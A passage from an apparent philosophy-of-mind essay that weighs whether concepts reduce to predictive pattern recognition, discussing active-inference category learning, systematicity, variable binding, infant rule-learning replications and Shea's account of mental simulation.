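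If Barrett and Miller are right, their proposal helps explain which patterns matter to a thinker. McAllister objected that any data set contains infinitely many patterns, but a body's needs would select very few of them. The proposal explains less well how the same concept can recur in different thoughts. Barrett and Miller suggest that a category may be a "signal processing event" and not a representation that the animal has. But a person who backs away from one dog and greets another can also think that both are dogs, or wonder whether dogs descend from wolves when she has no need to act. Something has to connect those occasions. The proposal therefore seems to describe how people apply a category in a situation, but leaves open what they have when they aren't applying it.

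### Making room for a new category

A predictive model also needs a way to learn hidden causes it doesn't yet represent. Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated this in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (2020) by giving an artificial agent spare slots for new categories. They used active inference, a version of predictive processing in which the agent also chooses actions based on the observations it expects them to produce.

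The agent saw eight kinds of animal, one for each combination of large or small, grey or colourful, and wings or gills. The hawk, for example, was large and grey with wings, and the sturgeon was large and grey with gills. The agent had eight slots, each able to hold the probabilities of an animal's features. In a blank slot, every feature had about an even chance.

Suppose the agent knows every animal except the sturgeon, and each filled slot gives each of its own animal's features a probability of 0.99 (an invented figure). When a sturgeon appears, the hawk slot fits the sturgeon's size and colour but not its gills, so it gives the combination a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. None of the other filled slots does better. The blank slot gives the combination 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. The blank slot is therefore the best explanation, and the agent begins to fill it by counting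 which features occur. When a hawk appears, the hawk slot gives its features a probability of about 0.97, and the blank slot stays blank.

While the agent was learning, nobody told it which animal it was seeing. The researchers later tested it by letting it name the animal or, if it was unsure, say only "bird" or "fish". They repeated each simulation eight times.

| What the agent knew at the start | Accuracy after 2,000 observations |
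|---|---|
| Every animal but one | 100% |
| Every animal but two | 98.75% on average |
| The four fish but none of the birds | 92.5–98.8% in six runs, 72.5% in two |
| Only the difference between birds and fish | 93–98% in seven runs, 84.4% in one |
| Nothing | 81.2% on average |

The agent needed about 50 observations to learn a single missing animal. When it failed, it had usually merged two animals into a broader category, such as "large birds". It did better if it already knew the difference between birds and fish, much as children tend to learn "dog" before "chihuahua". In a separate test, the agent saw only the seven animals it knew, and it left the spare slot empty for all 80 trials. It began to fill the slot when a hawk appeared.

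Spare slots can also fill up with distinctions that aren't worth keeping. Smith and colleagues therefore compared the full model with simpler ones that had fewer categories. As with the strings of bits in Gładziejewski's example, a simpler model wins if it loses little accuracy. The agent could then empty the slots that the simpler model didn't need and use them for other animals. The researchers showed the agent between two and seven kinds of animal, 250 times each, and ran each version 100 times.

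| Animals shown | Runs that kept the right number | Number kept most often |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 7 |
| 6 | 69 | 6 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 4 | 45 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |

The method was moderately successful with four or more animals but never kept the right number with two or three. With three, the agent usually merged two of them. With two, it kept several copies of "bird" and "fish", although its reports still distinguished only those two categories. The errors seem to have come from imperfectly learned features, because the method always chose the right number when the researchers supplied the correct features in advance.

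In a final test, the agent had to say whether an animal could be seen from a distance, which was true only of large, colourful ones. It answered correctly every time about a parrot, although it had never seen one. It isn't obvious how, because a parrot differs by one feature from the whale shark ("yes") but also from the hawk and the parakeet (both "no"), so choosing the answer for most of the similar animals would have given the wrong result.

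Like the small network that learned to pick out red things, the agent of Smith and colleagues acquired categories it hadn't represented before, and it did so without a trainer's corrections. However, the designers supplied the three kinds of feature and the number of slots, so the agent never had to discover that size or colour mattered. It can also represent only one animal at a time, so it can learn what a hawk is and what a pigeon is, but it can't represent a hawk chasing a pigeon. Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, developed the approach in a model that has more levels and also pursues goals.

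### Thoughts of every scale

The philosopher Daniel Williams argues that this kind of limit affects predictive processing in general. His first objection is that people can think about things of any size, duration or degree of abstraction:

1. In predictive processing, higher levels represent larger and longer-lasting regularities.
2. Concepts and beliefs belong to the higher levels.
3. People have concepts of things that are tiny or brief, and of things that have no size or duration at all.
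4. Therefore concepts don't belong to a particular part of the hierarchy.

Some concepts are hard to explain as parts of a predictive model. A physicist can have beliefs about particles that move at nearly the speed of light. A blind person can think about patches of light, but not by reactivating visual experiences she never had. The number 3 and postmodernism are even harder to explain. Williams thinks they cause no sensory input, so it isn't clear how a process that infers the causes of its input would come to represent them.

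Defenders of predictive processing can give up the first premise and say that a level represents whatever best predicts the level below, regardless of size. A representation of a dog, for example, predicts a certain smell and sound as well as a shape, and it isn't clear that the dog is on a larger scale than any of these. Williams answers that they then need another principle for locating concepts in the hierarchy, and he doubts that one principle could cover electrons, Paris and a football team's defensive strategy. If there isn't one, concepts seem to form a separate system that can represent anything, and the hierarchy no longer explains them.

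Rappe replies that Williams confuses a representation's position in the hierarchy with the size of what it represents. A high level can represent a tiny insect as part of a larger scene, and it can do so as quickly as a low level can, because all the levels update together. The theory only has to say that concepts are further from the senses than the representations they summarise, so it doesn't have to reserve one region for them. This reply seems right about insects and particles, and it preserves the reduction because it adds nothing to the predictive model. Numbers are also less of a problem than Williams suggests, at least to begin with, because knowing that a bag contains three plums helps to predict what someone will feel when she reaches into it. But that explains how she represents three plums better than it explains how she thinks about the number three.

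Williams also worries about how representations at different levels combine. In the models he discusses, a level influences a distant one only through the levels between them. Yet people can easily wonder what would have to change for an elephant to move faster than light, a thought that combines a large, familiar animal with a law of physics. Rappe's point about simultaneous updating explains how information could travel between the levels, but not how the elephant becomes the subject of that thought.

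### Everyone who owns a dog feeds it

Williams's second objection concerns the structure of thoughts. He takes the models in predictive processing to be probabilistic graphical models, which consist of a fixed set of variables, such as "the plum is ripe" and "the plum is soft", with links that show how the probability of one depends on another. He argues that such a model can express no more than propositional logic, which treats each statement as a unit. First-order logic can also represent objects, their properties and relations, and has words like "every" and "some". Many ordinary thoughts seem to need at least first-order logic.

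One example is the thought that everyone who owns a dog feeds it. In first-order logic, this means that for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person, *y* is a dog and *x* owns *y*, then *x* feeds *y*. The variables let the thought apply to people and dogs the thinker has never met, and ensure that "it" refers to the dog the person owns.

Suppose a graphical model contains two people, Ann and Ben, and two dogs, Rex and Fly. It needs a variable for "Ann owns Rex" and another for "Ann feeds Rex", with a link that makes the second very probable if the first is true. Doing the same for the other three pairs brings the total to eight variables and four links. With 100 people and 50 dogs, the model needs 10,000 variables and 5,000 links. These links might predict every feeding correctly, but if Cara arrives with a new puppy, the model has no variables for her and predicts nothing about her. A person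 who has the general thought that people feed the dogs they own can infer immediately that Cara feeds the puppy.

Adding a variable, "dog owners feed their dogs", wouldn't solve the problem. The variable would have no parts that refer to owners or dogs, so it could affect the prediction about Ann and Rex only through a link someone had added for them. Engineers could write an instruction to create the variables and the link whenever a new person and a new dog appear, but that instruction applies to any *x* and any *y*, so it already has the structure the graph lacked.

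Williams's argument works against models with a fixed list of variables, but he doesn't claim that it works against every predictive system. He mentions probabilistic programs, which combine probabilities with the structure of a programming language. A single rule in such a program could assign a probability of 0.98 to any owner feeding any dog they own. The program could apply the rule to Cara, compare the prediction with what she does, and adjust the probability. A defender of predictive processing could say that the brain contains something similar and still learns by reducing its prediction errors.

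This reply preserves the reduction only if the rule counts as a way of using patterns. The figure of 0.98 describes a pattern, but the program also has symbols that stand for any person and any dog, and these are close to what opponents of reduction say is missing. Williams adds that the reply makes predictive processing less informative. The claim that the brain reduces prediction errors is compatible with almost any kind of representation, so by itself it does little to explain why thought has the structure it does.

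### Leaving the structure to language

Another possibility is that thought gets its structure from language. Williams doubts this because people seem to understand physical objects and other minds in a structured way before they can speak, and because it is hard to see how they could learn a language without already being able to represent what its sentences express. Even if language were responsible, someone would still have to explain how a predictive model could acquire that structure from it.

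Rappe tries to meet this challenge with a purely predictive account. She argues that people know their conscious thoughts but not the processes that produce them. In experiments on "choice blindness", people who were shown the opposite of their questionnaire answers then defended views they had rejected. Similarly, a thought may seem to consist of separate concepts in a certain order because people experience it in words, although the process that produces it doesn't combine separate concepts.

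Rappe illustrates this with sound. A sentence contains its words one after another, while the simple tones in a complex musical tone all sound throughout, though a machine can still identify them. A thought might have components only in the way a complex tone does. That could be enough to explain why people who can think some thoughts can also think related ones.

In her proposal, the brain has one predictive hierarchy for perception and concepts and another for language, connected at many levels. When someone thinks that a cat is on the mat, units for the cat, the mat and their relation become active in the first hierarchy and make certain words more probable in the second. The language hierarchy supplies "is" and "a" from its own predictions about grammar. Each hierarchy keeps adjusting until it is consistent, both internally and with the other.

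However, adding components together doesn't preserve their order. The sum of the components for "plum", "pear" and "riper" is the same whichever fruit is riper. The brain could use one component for the plum as the riper fruit and another for the plum as the less ripe fruit, but it would then need to represent that both are about the plum.

Rappe's treatment of "not" faces a related problem. She suggests that the brain represents the thought being negated and then inhibits it. This fits evidence that people take longer to understand negative sentences, and that negated phrases produce less activity in the areas that represent the positive meaning. But someone who isn't thinking about the cat also has no active representation of a cat on the mat, so inhibition would have to leave something behind that distinguishes a person who thinks the cat isn't there from one who isn't thinking about it.

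For "every", Rappe refers readers to work by the philosopher Alex Kiefer, but her own sketch doesn't show how the two hierarchies would represent the thought about dog owners. Words such as "everyone" and "it" could be in the hierarchy for language, but if that hierarchy is also a graph with fixed variables, Williams can repeat his objection there. The thought's structure also can't be only a matter of how the thought feels, because the structure affects what people do. Someone who believes that everyone who owns a dog feeds it may, on first seeing Cara with a dog, ask her where she buys dog food. Both hierarchies are predictive, so Rappe's reply would preserve the reduction if it worked, but she hasn't yet shown that it works for the thoughts that cause the difficulty.

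### Prediction with several kinds of representation

Prediction may need more than one kind of representation. In *Above and beyond the concrete*, Gilead, Trope and Liberman (2019) accept that the mind predicts using a hierarchy that runs from concrete to abstract. But they argue that its levels differ in kind, and that people need all of them to predict things beyond the here and now.

Some representations belong to a single sense and group things that seem alike, such as the colours of two plums. Multimodal representations combine several senses and depend mainly on what occurs together in space and time, such as the look of a plum and its taste. Categorical representations depend mainly on social interaction. People learn from one another, for example, that "organic" can describe plums, eggs and cotton, which don't look alike or usually occur together.

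Gilead and colleagues add "predicators", representations that work like mathematical functions, taking other representations as inputs. "Riper than", for instance, takes two inputs, and swapping them changes the result. Predicators let people predict by logic. Someone who believes that all dog owners feed their dogs, and who hears that Cara has a puppy, can predict that Cara will buy dog food even if they have never seen her buy anything like it.

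Representations at several degrees of abstraction are also practical because they let people choose how specific a prediction to make, depending on their plans. A market will probably sell fruit, but that prediction isn't very informative. Predicting a bowl of dark plums at the left end of the second stall is much more useful, but also more likely to be wrong.

This view keeps the claim that concepts are for prediction, but drops the simpler claim that they are higher levels of the kind of model that perception uses. It provides much of the structure that Williams asks for, and contradicts the claim that a predictive mind can't have it. Whether it is still a reduction depends on the predicators. The careful reductionist can accept them if they are mechanisms that a system can build out of patterns by learning to predict. If the system must have them before it can learn to make such predictions,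 they belong to the separate repertoire that the reductionist's opponents say thought requires.

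## Reusable tokens placed in bounded patterns

Predicators keep their inputs in order, and a predictive system could do the same by storing two kinds of items. The first kind is reusable tokens, such as one for plums and one for Cara, each of which stays the same wherever the system uses it. The second kind is bounded patterns, such as "*x* is riper than *y*", each with a fixed number of open positions. To represent something, the system temporarily links, or binds, tokens to positions and then makes predictions from the filled pattern.

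The parts of this proposal come from different people. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs symbols that can recombine. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued that it also needs variables, positions that different items can fill. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that learns templates by predicting sequences and then binds new symbols to the positions in them. *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* (Pesonen, 2026) reviews research on mental models, where the connection with prediction also appears. Many psychologists think that long-term memory contains schemata, or general knowledge of what to expect in familiar situations. People combine several schemata into a model of a particular event, even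 one that hasn't happened.

### Fifty thousand thoughts from seventy items

Suppose a system stores 70 items: 50 tokens and 20 patterns with two positions each. Each pattern can be filled in 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways, so the system can form 20 × 2,500 = 50,000 filled patterns. With one more token, it can immediately form another 2,020. If any token can go in any position, the system would meet Evans's generality constraint within this repertoire.

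The system can also infer one filled pattern from another. Suppose it has a token for Cara and another for her puppy:

1. The system learns that Cara owns the puppy, so it binds Cara to *x* and the puppy to *y* in "*x* owns *y*".
2. A stored link connects this pattern to "*x* feeds *y*". It sends whatever is in the first position to the first position, and whatever is in the second to the second.
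3. The system copies both tokens across the link and predicts that Cara very probably feeds the puppy.
4. If she doesn't, the prediction error slightly lowers the probability for every owner and every pet.

A single link therefore covers all 2,500 pairs and any pair that includes someone new, which a link in a graph with fixed variables couldn't do. Other links can change the order of the tokens. For example, the system can predict "*y* fled from *x*" from "*x* chased *y*" by moving the first token to the second position and the second token to the first. It can infer from "the dog chased the cat" that the cat fled from the dog, even if it has never represented a cat fleeing from anything.

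### The systematicity challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of its connections. They began from the observation that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John:

1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others that rearrange its parts.
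2. If thoughts are structures of recombinable symbols, this is to be expected, because the same symbols and the same structure are enough for both thoughts.
3. A network could learn to represent that John loves Mary without being able to represent that Mary loves John.
4. Therefore connectionism doesn't explain why these abilities come together.

A trainer could easily get a network to represent both thoughts by training it on both. But then it would represent both because of the trainer's choice of examples, and people seem able to reverse a thought without having met the reversed version. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that a network could contain recombinable symbols, but they said connectionism would then only describe how the brain implements a system of symbols, and would not be a rival theory of thought.

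Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. An engineer could build a system in which the token for Mary fits only the second position of "*x* loves *y*". The token-and-pattern proposal therefore explains systematicity only if it includes a general way of binding tokens to positions, and it is hard to see how a network of simple units could do this. A network that only activates the units for the parts together loses the order of the parts, and Rappe's account has the same problem.

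In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed that a network can preserve the order with ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the activity of two units represents a plum as (1, 2) and a pear as (3, 1). Adding these gives (4, 3) whichever fruit is riper. Smolensky's method also gives numbers to the positions, for instance (1, 1) for the riper fruit and (1, −1) for the less ripe one. The network multiplies each fruit by both of its position's numbers, then adds the results:

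| Thought | Total using the first position numbers | Total using the second position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The plum is riper than the pear | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| The pear is riper than the plum | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

The two thoughts now differ, and the network can recover their parts. It finds the riper fruit in the first row by adding the two totals and halving the result, which gives (1, 2), the plum. It finds the less ripe fruit by subtracting the second total from the first and halving the result, which gives (3, 1), the pear. The plum has the same numbers in both thoughts, so it counts as a reusable token, although no single unit stands for it.

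Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that the plum isn't present in these totals the way a word is present in a sentence, and so can't cause anything. This seems too strict. If later steps reliably extract the plum and do something different when it is in the other position, it is hard to see what more its presence would add. But Smolensky's method includes positions, tokens and a rule for combining them, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that he had described how a network implements symbols.

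### Positions that have to match

Some patterns require two positions to contain the same thing. The sequence "ga ti ga" has the form A-B-A, in which the third syllable repeats the first. With 50 tokens, three independent positions can be filled in 125,000 ways, and the first and third match in only 2,500 of them. To represent the A-B-A pattern, the system needs either a way to check whether two tokens are identical or a single position that it uses twice.

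Marcus bases his argument for variables on cases like this. In one example, a network learns to copy binary numbers. If all its training numbers end in 0, it can copy new numbers that end in 0, but when the input is 1111 it tends to output 1110. Each output unit learns from its own errors, and the last unit has only had to produce 0. People who see the same examples usually expect 1111, as if they had learned "the output is *x*, whatever *x* is".

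The rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the training examples as well as copying every digit does, so the network's answer isn't a mistake. The example shows only that people and this kind of network generalise differently. A supporter of networks could say that people expect copying because they have copied so many things in their lives. Marcus needed evidence from learners with much less experience to support his view.

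### Infants and three-syllable sentences

In 1999, Marcus and colleagues tested infants about seven months old. Each infant listened to two minutes of synthetic speech, consisting of sixteen three-syllable "sentences" played three times each. Some infants heard only A-B-A sentences, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard only A-B-B sentences, such as "ga ti ti". The experimenters then played sentences made of entirely new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker beside a flashing light, and measured how long the infants looked at the light.

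The second experiment used different syllables, because the infants in the first could have used a regularity in the consonants. The third compared A-A-B with A-B-B, so that infants couldn't succeed just by noticing whether a syllable was repeated immediately. Each experiment had sixteen infants.

| Patterns compared | Average looking time, familiar pattern | Average looking time, new pattern | Infants who looked longer for the new pattern |
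|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-A and A-B-B | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| A-B-A and A-B-B, different syllables | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| A-A-B and A-B-B | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 16 of 16 |

Infants can learn which syllables tend to follow which, but this wouldn't have helped them here because they had never heard the test syllables. Marcus and colleagues also found that a popular type of network, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence, couldn't distinguish the two kinds of test sentence. They concluded that infants learn both statistics and rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

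The psychologists James McClelland and David Plaut replied that statistics might be enough if infants apply them to something other than the syllables. The sentences might have had uncontrolled differences in loudness, for example. Infants might also register whether each syllable is the same as the one before, so that "ga ga ti" becomes "same, different" and "ga ti ti" becomes "different, same". They could then learn either sequence by statistics and recognise it in new syllables. The bee model likewise passed a test of sameness by using an existing response to repetition.

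Marcus answered that detecting a repetition means storing one item and comparing the next with it, which he counts as using a variable. If he is right, this rival explanation includes part of what it was supposed to replace. But a detector for immediate repetition does much less than a general system of variables. For instance, it can't compare the first and third syllables unless it can ignore the second.

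In another reply, the psychologists Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes trained a network on the first set of syllables and then fixed some of its internal connections. When they presented the new syllables several times, the network learned to link them to its existing structure by changing only the remaining connections. It transferred some of what it had learned without an explicit rule. However, the researchers had chosen which connections to fix, and the network kept learning during the test.

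For two decades, most of this debate took the infants' success for granted. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found that looking times for the two patterns differed by an average of about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect was larger for stimuli that are meaningful to infants, such as speech and pictures of dogs, than for tones or abstract shapes. Rabagliati and colleagues concluded that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, couldn't explain the effect away.

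More recent experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment as closely as they could, using the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. On average, the infants looked for 6.52 seconds when they heard the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds when they heard the new one. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is only moderate evidence against an effect. The syllables were English and most of the infants were Dutch, so the infants may have needed longer to get used to the sounds. Two laboratories also had technical faults.

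Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories, using new syllables designed for infants from many language backgrounds. They found strong evidence of no effect, and 30 of their 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. Their paper is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. *Brief Report* describes a follow-up in which 86 of these infants took a version of the test twice, six months apart, and showed no evidence of rule learning at either age.

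The 1999 results are therefore no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds use variables. Infants that age may still use them, since looking times are a noisy measure and an infant may notice a pattern without finding its violation interesting. Adults can tell that "wo fe wo" has the same form as "ga ti ga", so something in the adult mind has to check for identity. The failed replications weaken the argument that this ability is present so early that infants probably don't learn it from experience.

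### Binding new symbols to a learned template

The model of Swaminathan and colleagues shows in detail how a system that learns by prediction could use positions. It has many internal states, each of which outputs one symbol, and it learns which states tend to follow which. Several states can output the same symbol in different contexts. For example, the word "bank" has one state for "river bank" and another for "bank robber".

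These states already allow some recombination. If the model learns "bread and butter" and "milk and honey", and both phrases pass through the same state for "and", it will also accept "bread and honey". But this happens because the state doesn't record what came before "and", whereas reversing a list requires a record of which item was where.

The researchers therefore group the states into slots. All the states in a slot have to output the same symbol, so a slot works like a position that the model can use more than once. A template for reversing a list of four items has four slots, each of which occurs once in the input and once in the output. When the model meets a list of new symbols, it rebinds the slots:

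1. For each place in the sequence, the model uses the symbols in all the other places to predict the symbol there.
2. Where it makes a confident prediction that turns out to be right, as it usually does for brackets, it keeps the existing binding.
3. Where it makes a confident prediction that turns out to be wrong, it marks the slot for rebinding.
4. It changes the symbols that the marked slots output, but leaves the connections between states as they were.

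The need for matching also helps the model choose a template. Suppose it sees the input *p q r s* and the output *s r q p*. The brackets and the length of the list fit three of its templates:

| Template | Order of the slots in the output | Result of binding |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Every slot has one symbol |
| Move each item forward | 4, 1, 2, 3 | Slot 1 would need to be both *p* and *r* |
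| Move each item back | 2, 3, 4, 1 | Slot 2 would need to be both *q* and *s* |

Only the first template binds consistently, so the model applies it to the next list.

Swaminathan and colleagues trained the model on thirteen operations on lists and grids, such as reversing a list or repeating each item. The 13,000 training examples used symbols from a vocabulary of 676 pairs of capital letters. Every list and grid in the tests contained new symbols. Some tests gave an instruction in words, and others gave only one example of the operation. The best version of the model could apply what it had learned in both cases, and versions with more internal states were more accurate. Without rebinding, the model couldn't find the right template even when given a complete example.

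The researchers also trained the model on English text and replaced a word in each of five sentences with one it had never seen. After reading that nobody had found life on other "terras", the model used "terras" to complete a sentence about seven others that go around the sun. The new word takes over the place of "planets". This is a quick way to learn a synonym, but most new words aren't synonyms of old ones. Five chosen sentences also can't show how often the method works.

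The templates also have a limited size. One of the reversal templates works only for lists of five items. Another can stop at the closing bracket, so it handles lists of different lengths, but each additional item needs its own slot. A template with six slots can't reverse a list of seven different items. A person who understands what reversing means can reverse a list of any length, given a pencil and enough time.

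### Restrictions, "not" and "every"

The system with 50 tokens and 20 patterns can form 50,000 filled patterns, including "the plum chased the cat." If ten of its tokens stand for animals and only animals can chase, "*x* chased *y*" has 500 acceptable fillings instead of 2,500. Engineers could enforce this by attaching a list of permitted tokens to each position, but a new token wouldn't be on any list. They could instead let the *x* position accept anything the system represents as an animal, which would cover new animals too.

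A strict rule of either kind would prevent the system from representing a cartoon in which a plum chases a cat. A better design would let the system form the thought and give it a very low probability. This agrees with Camp's view that people can think that Caesar is a prime number, and it lets the system revise its estimates of what chases what.

Negation is harder. The simplest method is to add a mark that means "not" to a filled pattern, so that the system can represent that the plum is not ripe. The mark has to change what the system infers, so that it no longer predicts that the plum will be sweet, but leave the tokens in place, so that the thought is still about the plum. This would solve the problem with Rappe's account, in which inhibiting a representation may leave nothing behind. But one mark per pattern can't distinguish "not every plum is ripe" from "every plum is not ripe". The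 system also has to represent what the "not" applies to.

"Every" raises a different problem. The link from "*x* owns *y*" to "*x* feeds *y*" makes the system behave as if it believed that all owners feed their pets, but the system can't have that thought. It can't wonder whether the generalisation is true, deny it, or tell someone about it, because it can bind tokens only to the positions in a pattern, and no pattern contains the link.

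To represent the generalisation as a thought, the system would need a pattern such as "whenever *p*, *q*", with "*x* owns *y*" in the place of *p* and "*x* feeds *y*" in the place of *q*. It would have to leave *x* and *y* open while keeping track that *x* is the same in both. The system needs variables that it can carry from one pattern into another. Ordinary binding isn't enough, because it fills positions with particular tokens.

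### Patterns inside patterns

The thought that Anna believes that the dog chased the cat contains another whole thought. Engineers could add a pattern with three positions, "*x* believes that *y* chased *z*", but they would need another for "*x* believes that *y* owns *z*", and so on for all 20 patterns. To represent the thought that Ben doubts that Anna believes it, they would need a further set with four positions. However many patterns they added, someone could think a thought one level deeper.

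A better solution is to let a filled pattern act as a token. The system gives "the dog chased the cat" a temporary label and binds that label to the second position of "*x* believes *p*". Kurzweil's theory includes a similar step, in which a symbol for a whole arrangement becomes an element of a larger one. Any of the 50 tokens can be the believer and any of the 50,000 filled patterns can be the belief, so this one pattern adds 2,500,000 thoughts. If those thoughts can also be believed, there are another 125,000,000. The system still stores only 71 permanent items, and no pattern has more than two positions.

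Nesting also distinguishes the two thoughts about plums. In "not every plum is ripe", the thought about every plum goes inside "not *p*". In "every plum is not ripe", the negation goes inside the thought about every plum.

For this, the system must be able to open the label again, so that it can work out that Anna may be worried about the cat. It must also keep the contents separate from its own beliefs, because Anna can believe that the dog chased the cat even if the cat never fled. The usual link from "chased" to "fled from" must therefore apply only within Anna's beliefs.

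Nothing in this arrangement limits how deep the nesting can go, so the limit on each pattern's size doesn't have to limit what someone can think in principle, as long as she can put one pattern inside another. In practice, any real system has room for only so many labels at once. People have a similar limit. Most can follow "Ben doubts that Anna believes that the dog chased the cat", but get lost after a few more levels.

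### What the tokens stand for

So far, nothing explains why the token for plums is about plums. A computer could form all 50,000 patterns with numbers in place of the tokens. Pesonen thinks it is a mistake to look for meaning in the tokens themselves, because the parts of a mental model have no interpretation until someone puts them together and uses them. Similarly, if someone uses a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities are, the pepper mill stands for Kaunas only while she uses it that way.

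This fits the way people build a model of a new situation from whatever they have. But the pepper mill can stand for Kaunas today and a goalkeeper tomorrow, so reusing an object doesn't make two thoughts about the same thing. When the packing-house worker thinks that the plum is ripe and then that it will be sweet, she needs something that is about the plum both times. Pesonen could answer that the worker's goal stays the same between the two thoughts and keeps the interpretation fixed. That may explain a single task, but it explains less well how what she learns about plums in September helps her make jam in the winter.

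The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gives tokens a more definite connection to the world. In *Eliminating the “concept” concept* (2010), he agrees with Machery that cognitive science should stop using the notion of a concept, and proposes replacing it with category detectors and names. Category detectors allow people and animals to respond correctly to different kinds of things. Some are innate, but most develop through experience and correction. People combine names into propositions that can be true or false.

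Names let people learn categories without meeting any members. Someone who has never seen a medlar can learn that it is a small brown fruit that people eat when it seems to be rotting. If she already has detectors for fruit, brown things and rot, she can probably pick out medlars at a market. Harnad says that a description like this is a kind of category detector, as long as its words ultimately connect to categories that people have learned directly. If every word got its meaning only from other words, nobody could start learning what any of them meant.

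In Harnad's account, names are reusable tokens and propositions are filled patterns. He holds that a token is about plums because it connects to a detector that responds to plums. Kurzweil's recognisers still have a role here, because they can connect tokens to the world even if they can't combine with one another by themselves.

Harnad's account of how names combine is much less detailed. Detectors alone don't record which name is in which position, and it isn't clear what a detector for "not" or "every" would respond to. He says the ability to form propositions comes from language, which he thinks only humans have. An animal or infant would then have detectors but no tokens to combine. That may be true of the bees, but if Camp is right, a creature without language could still recombine some of its representations.

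Harnad says that once scientists understand these mechanisms, which of them we call concepts will be largely a matter of taste. He is right that dropping the word wouldn't change what the mechanisms do. But his replacement still has parts that recur in different thoughts and combine into propositions. That is much of what philosophers wanted concepts to explain, so his account still seems to include something like concepts.

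### Whether tokens are only more patterns

A reductionist can accept much of the token-and-pattern proposal. The pattern "*x* feeds *y*" records a regularity, and prediction errors set the probability of its link to "*x* owns *y*". Swaminathan and colleagues' model learned its templates by predicting sequences. Tokens also allow compression, because one link can replace 2,500, so a system that found the shortest description of its experience might well end up with something like tokens.

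Binding, by contrast, works the same way whatever the data are about, and isn't a regularity in the data about plums or dogs. The same is true of copying a token from one pattern to another, checking whether two tokens are identical, and giving a filled pattern a label. Swaminathan and colleagues supplied their model with both the requirement that all the states in a slot share a symbol and the procedure for rebinding. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the model succeeds because its designers gave it a way of handling symbols.

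The reductionist can consistently count operations such as binding and nesting as ways of using patterns, but this gives up the idea that having a concept is just a complicated form of recognition. A system could recognise every plum, dog and chase perfectly and still be unable to think that Anna believes the dog chased the cat. If it then acquired these operations, it could have the thought without getting any better at recognising anything.

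A reductionist can still claim that concepts need only learned patterns and a small set of mechanical operations on them. This is a substantial claim, which Feser, for example, would deny. To explain everything by prediction, she would also have to show that a system could acquire the operations by learning to predict. Swaminathan and colleagues suspect that language models have learned something similar to rebinding, but their model is not evidence for this, because it had the procedure from the start.

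## How concepts and pattern recognition work together in human thought

People can form thoughts they have never had by combining tokens freely, but this doesn't show them what would happen if those thoughts were true. Much of what people know about plums, stairs or angry dogs is in the systems they use to see, move and feel, and they can't put most of it into words. Shea argues that concepts connect these systems with general reasoning. On his account, people can combine a concept with almost any other, and using it also calls up specialised information about what it stands for.

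### A skiing crab in a graduation gown

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) asks readers to imagine a crab skiing in a graduation gown. They have presumably never seen one, so they have to start by combining concepts they already have. The resulting thought includes only that a crab is skiing and wearing a gown.

Each concept then contributes images and assumptions, which combine into a scene with details that the original thought did not include. The crab is probably going downhill. It must be doing something with its claws, perhaps holding the poles. If it is moving fast, the gown will be flapping behind it.

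A reader who takes the example a little further might notice that the hem of the gown could slide under the skis, and conclude that skiing in a long gown is dangerous. She may never have believed this before, and it is true of people as well as crabs.

Other details are less reliable. Shea says he had assumed the crab was male, although nothing in the description suggested it. A simulation fills gaps with whatever usually goes with the concepts, so its results are guesses until something else supports them.

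Shea gives a more practical example in his earlier paper. According to a tip in a climbing forum, a toothbrush on a telescopic pole can clean bird droppings off a high ledge. When he imagines doing this, he realises that the brush needs to stick out at an angle and that dirt could fall in his eyes. Anyone can check these conclusions by trying it.

People can learn from scenes they imagine. In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black published experiments in which people predicted when water would spill from a tilting glass. Suppose a wide glass and a narrow one are both 12 cm tall and filled to 9 cm. As a glass tilts, the water's surface pivots around the middle, and the water spills when the surface has risen 3 cm at the lower side. In a glass 6 cm wide, that side is 3 cm from the middle, so the water spills when the tangent of the angle is 3/3, at 45 degrees. In a glass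 10 cm wide, the side is 5 cm from the middle, so the tangent only has to reach 3/5, and the water spills at about 31 degrees.

People who tried to reason about the problem usually got the wrong answer, while those who imagined tilting the glass could get it right. Their systems for controlling movement had adjusted to years of carrying drinks, and imagining the action presumably let them use that learning instead of calculating tangents.

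### Planning a route without moving

Shea bases his explanation of how simulation works on research into rat navigation. Rats have neurons called place cells, each active when the animal is in a particular place. As a rat explores, cells for neighbouring places form links, so activity in one tends to activate the other. The links come to match the layout of the area.

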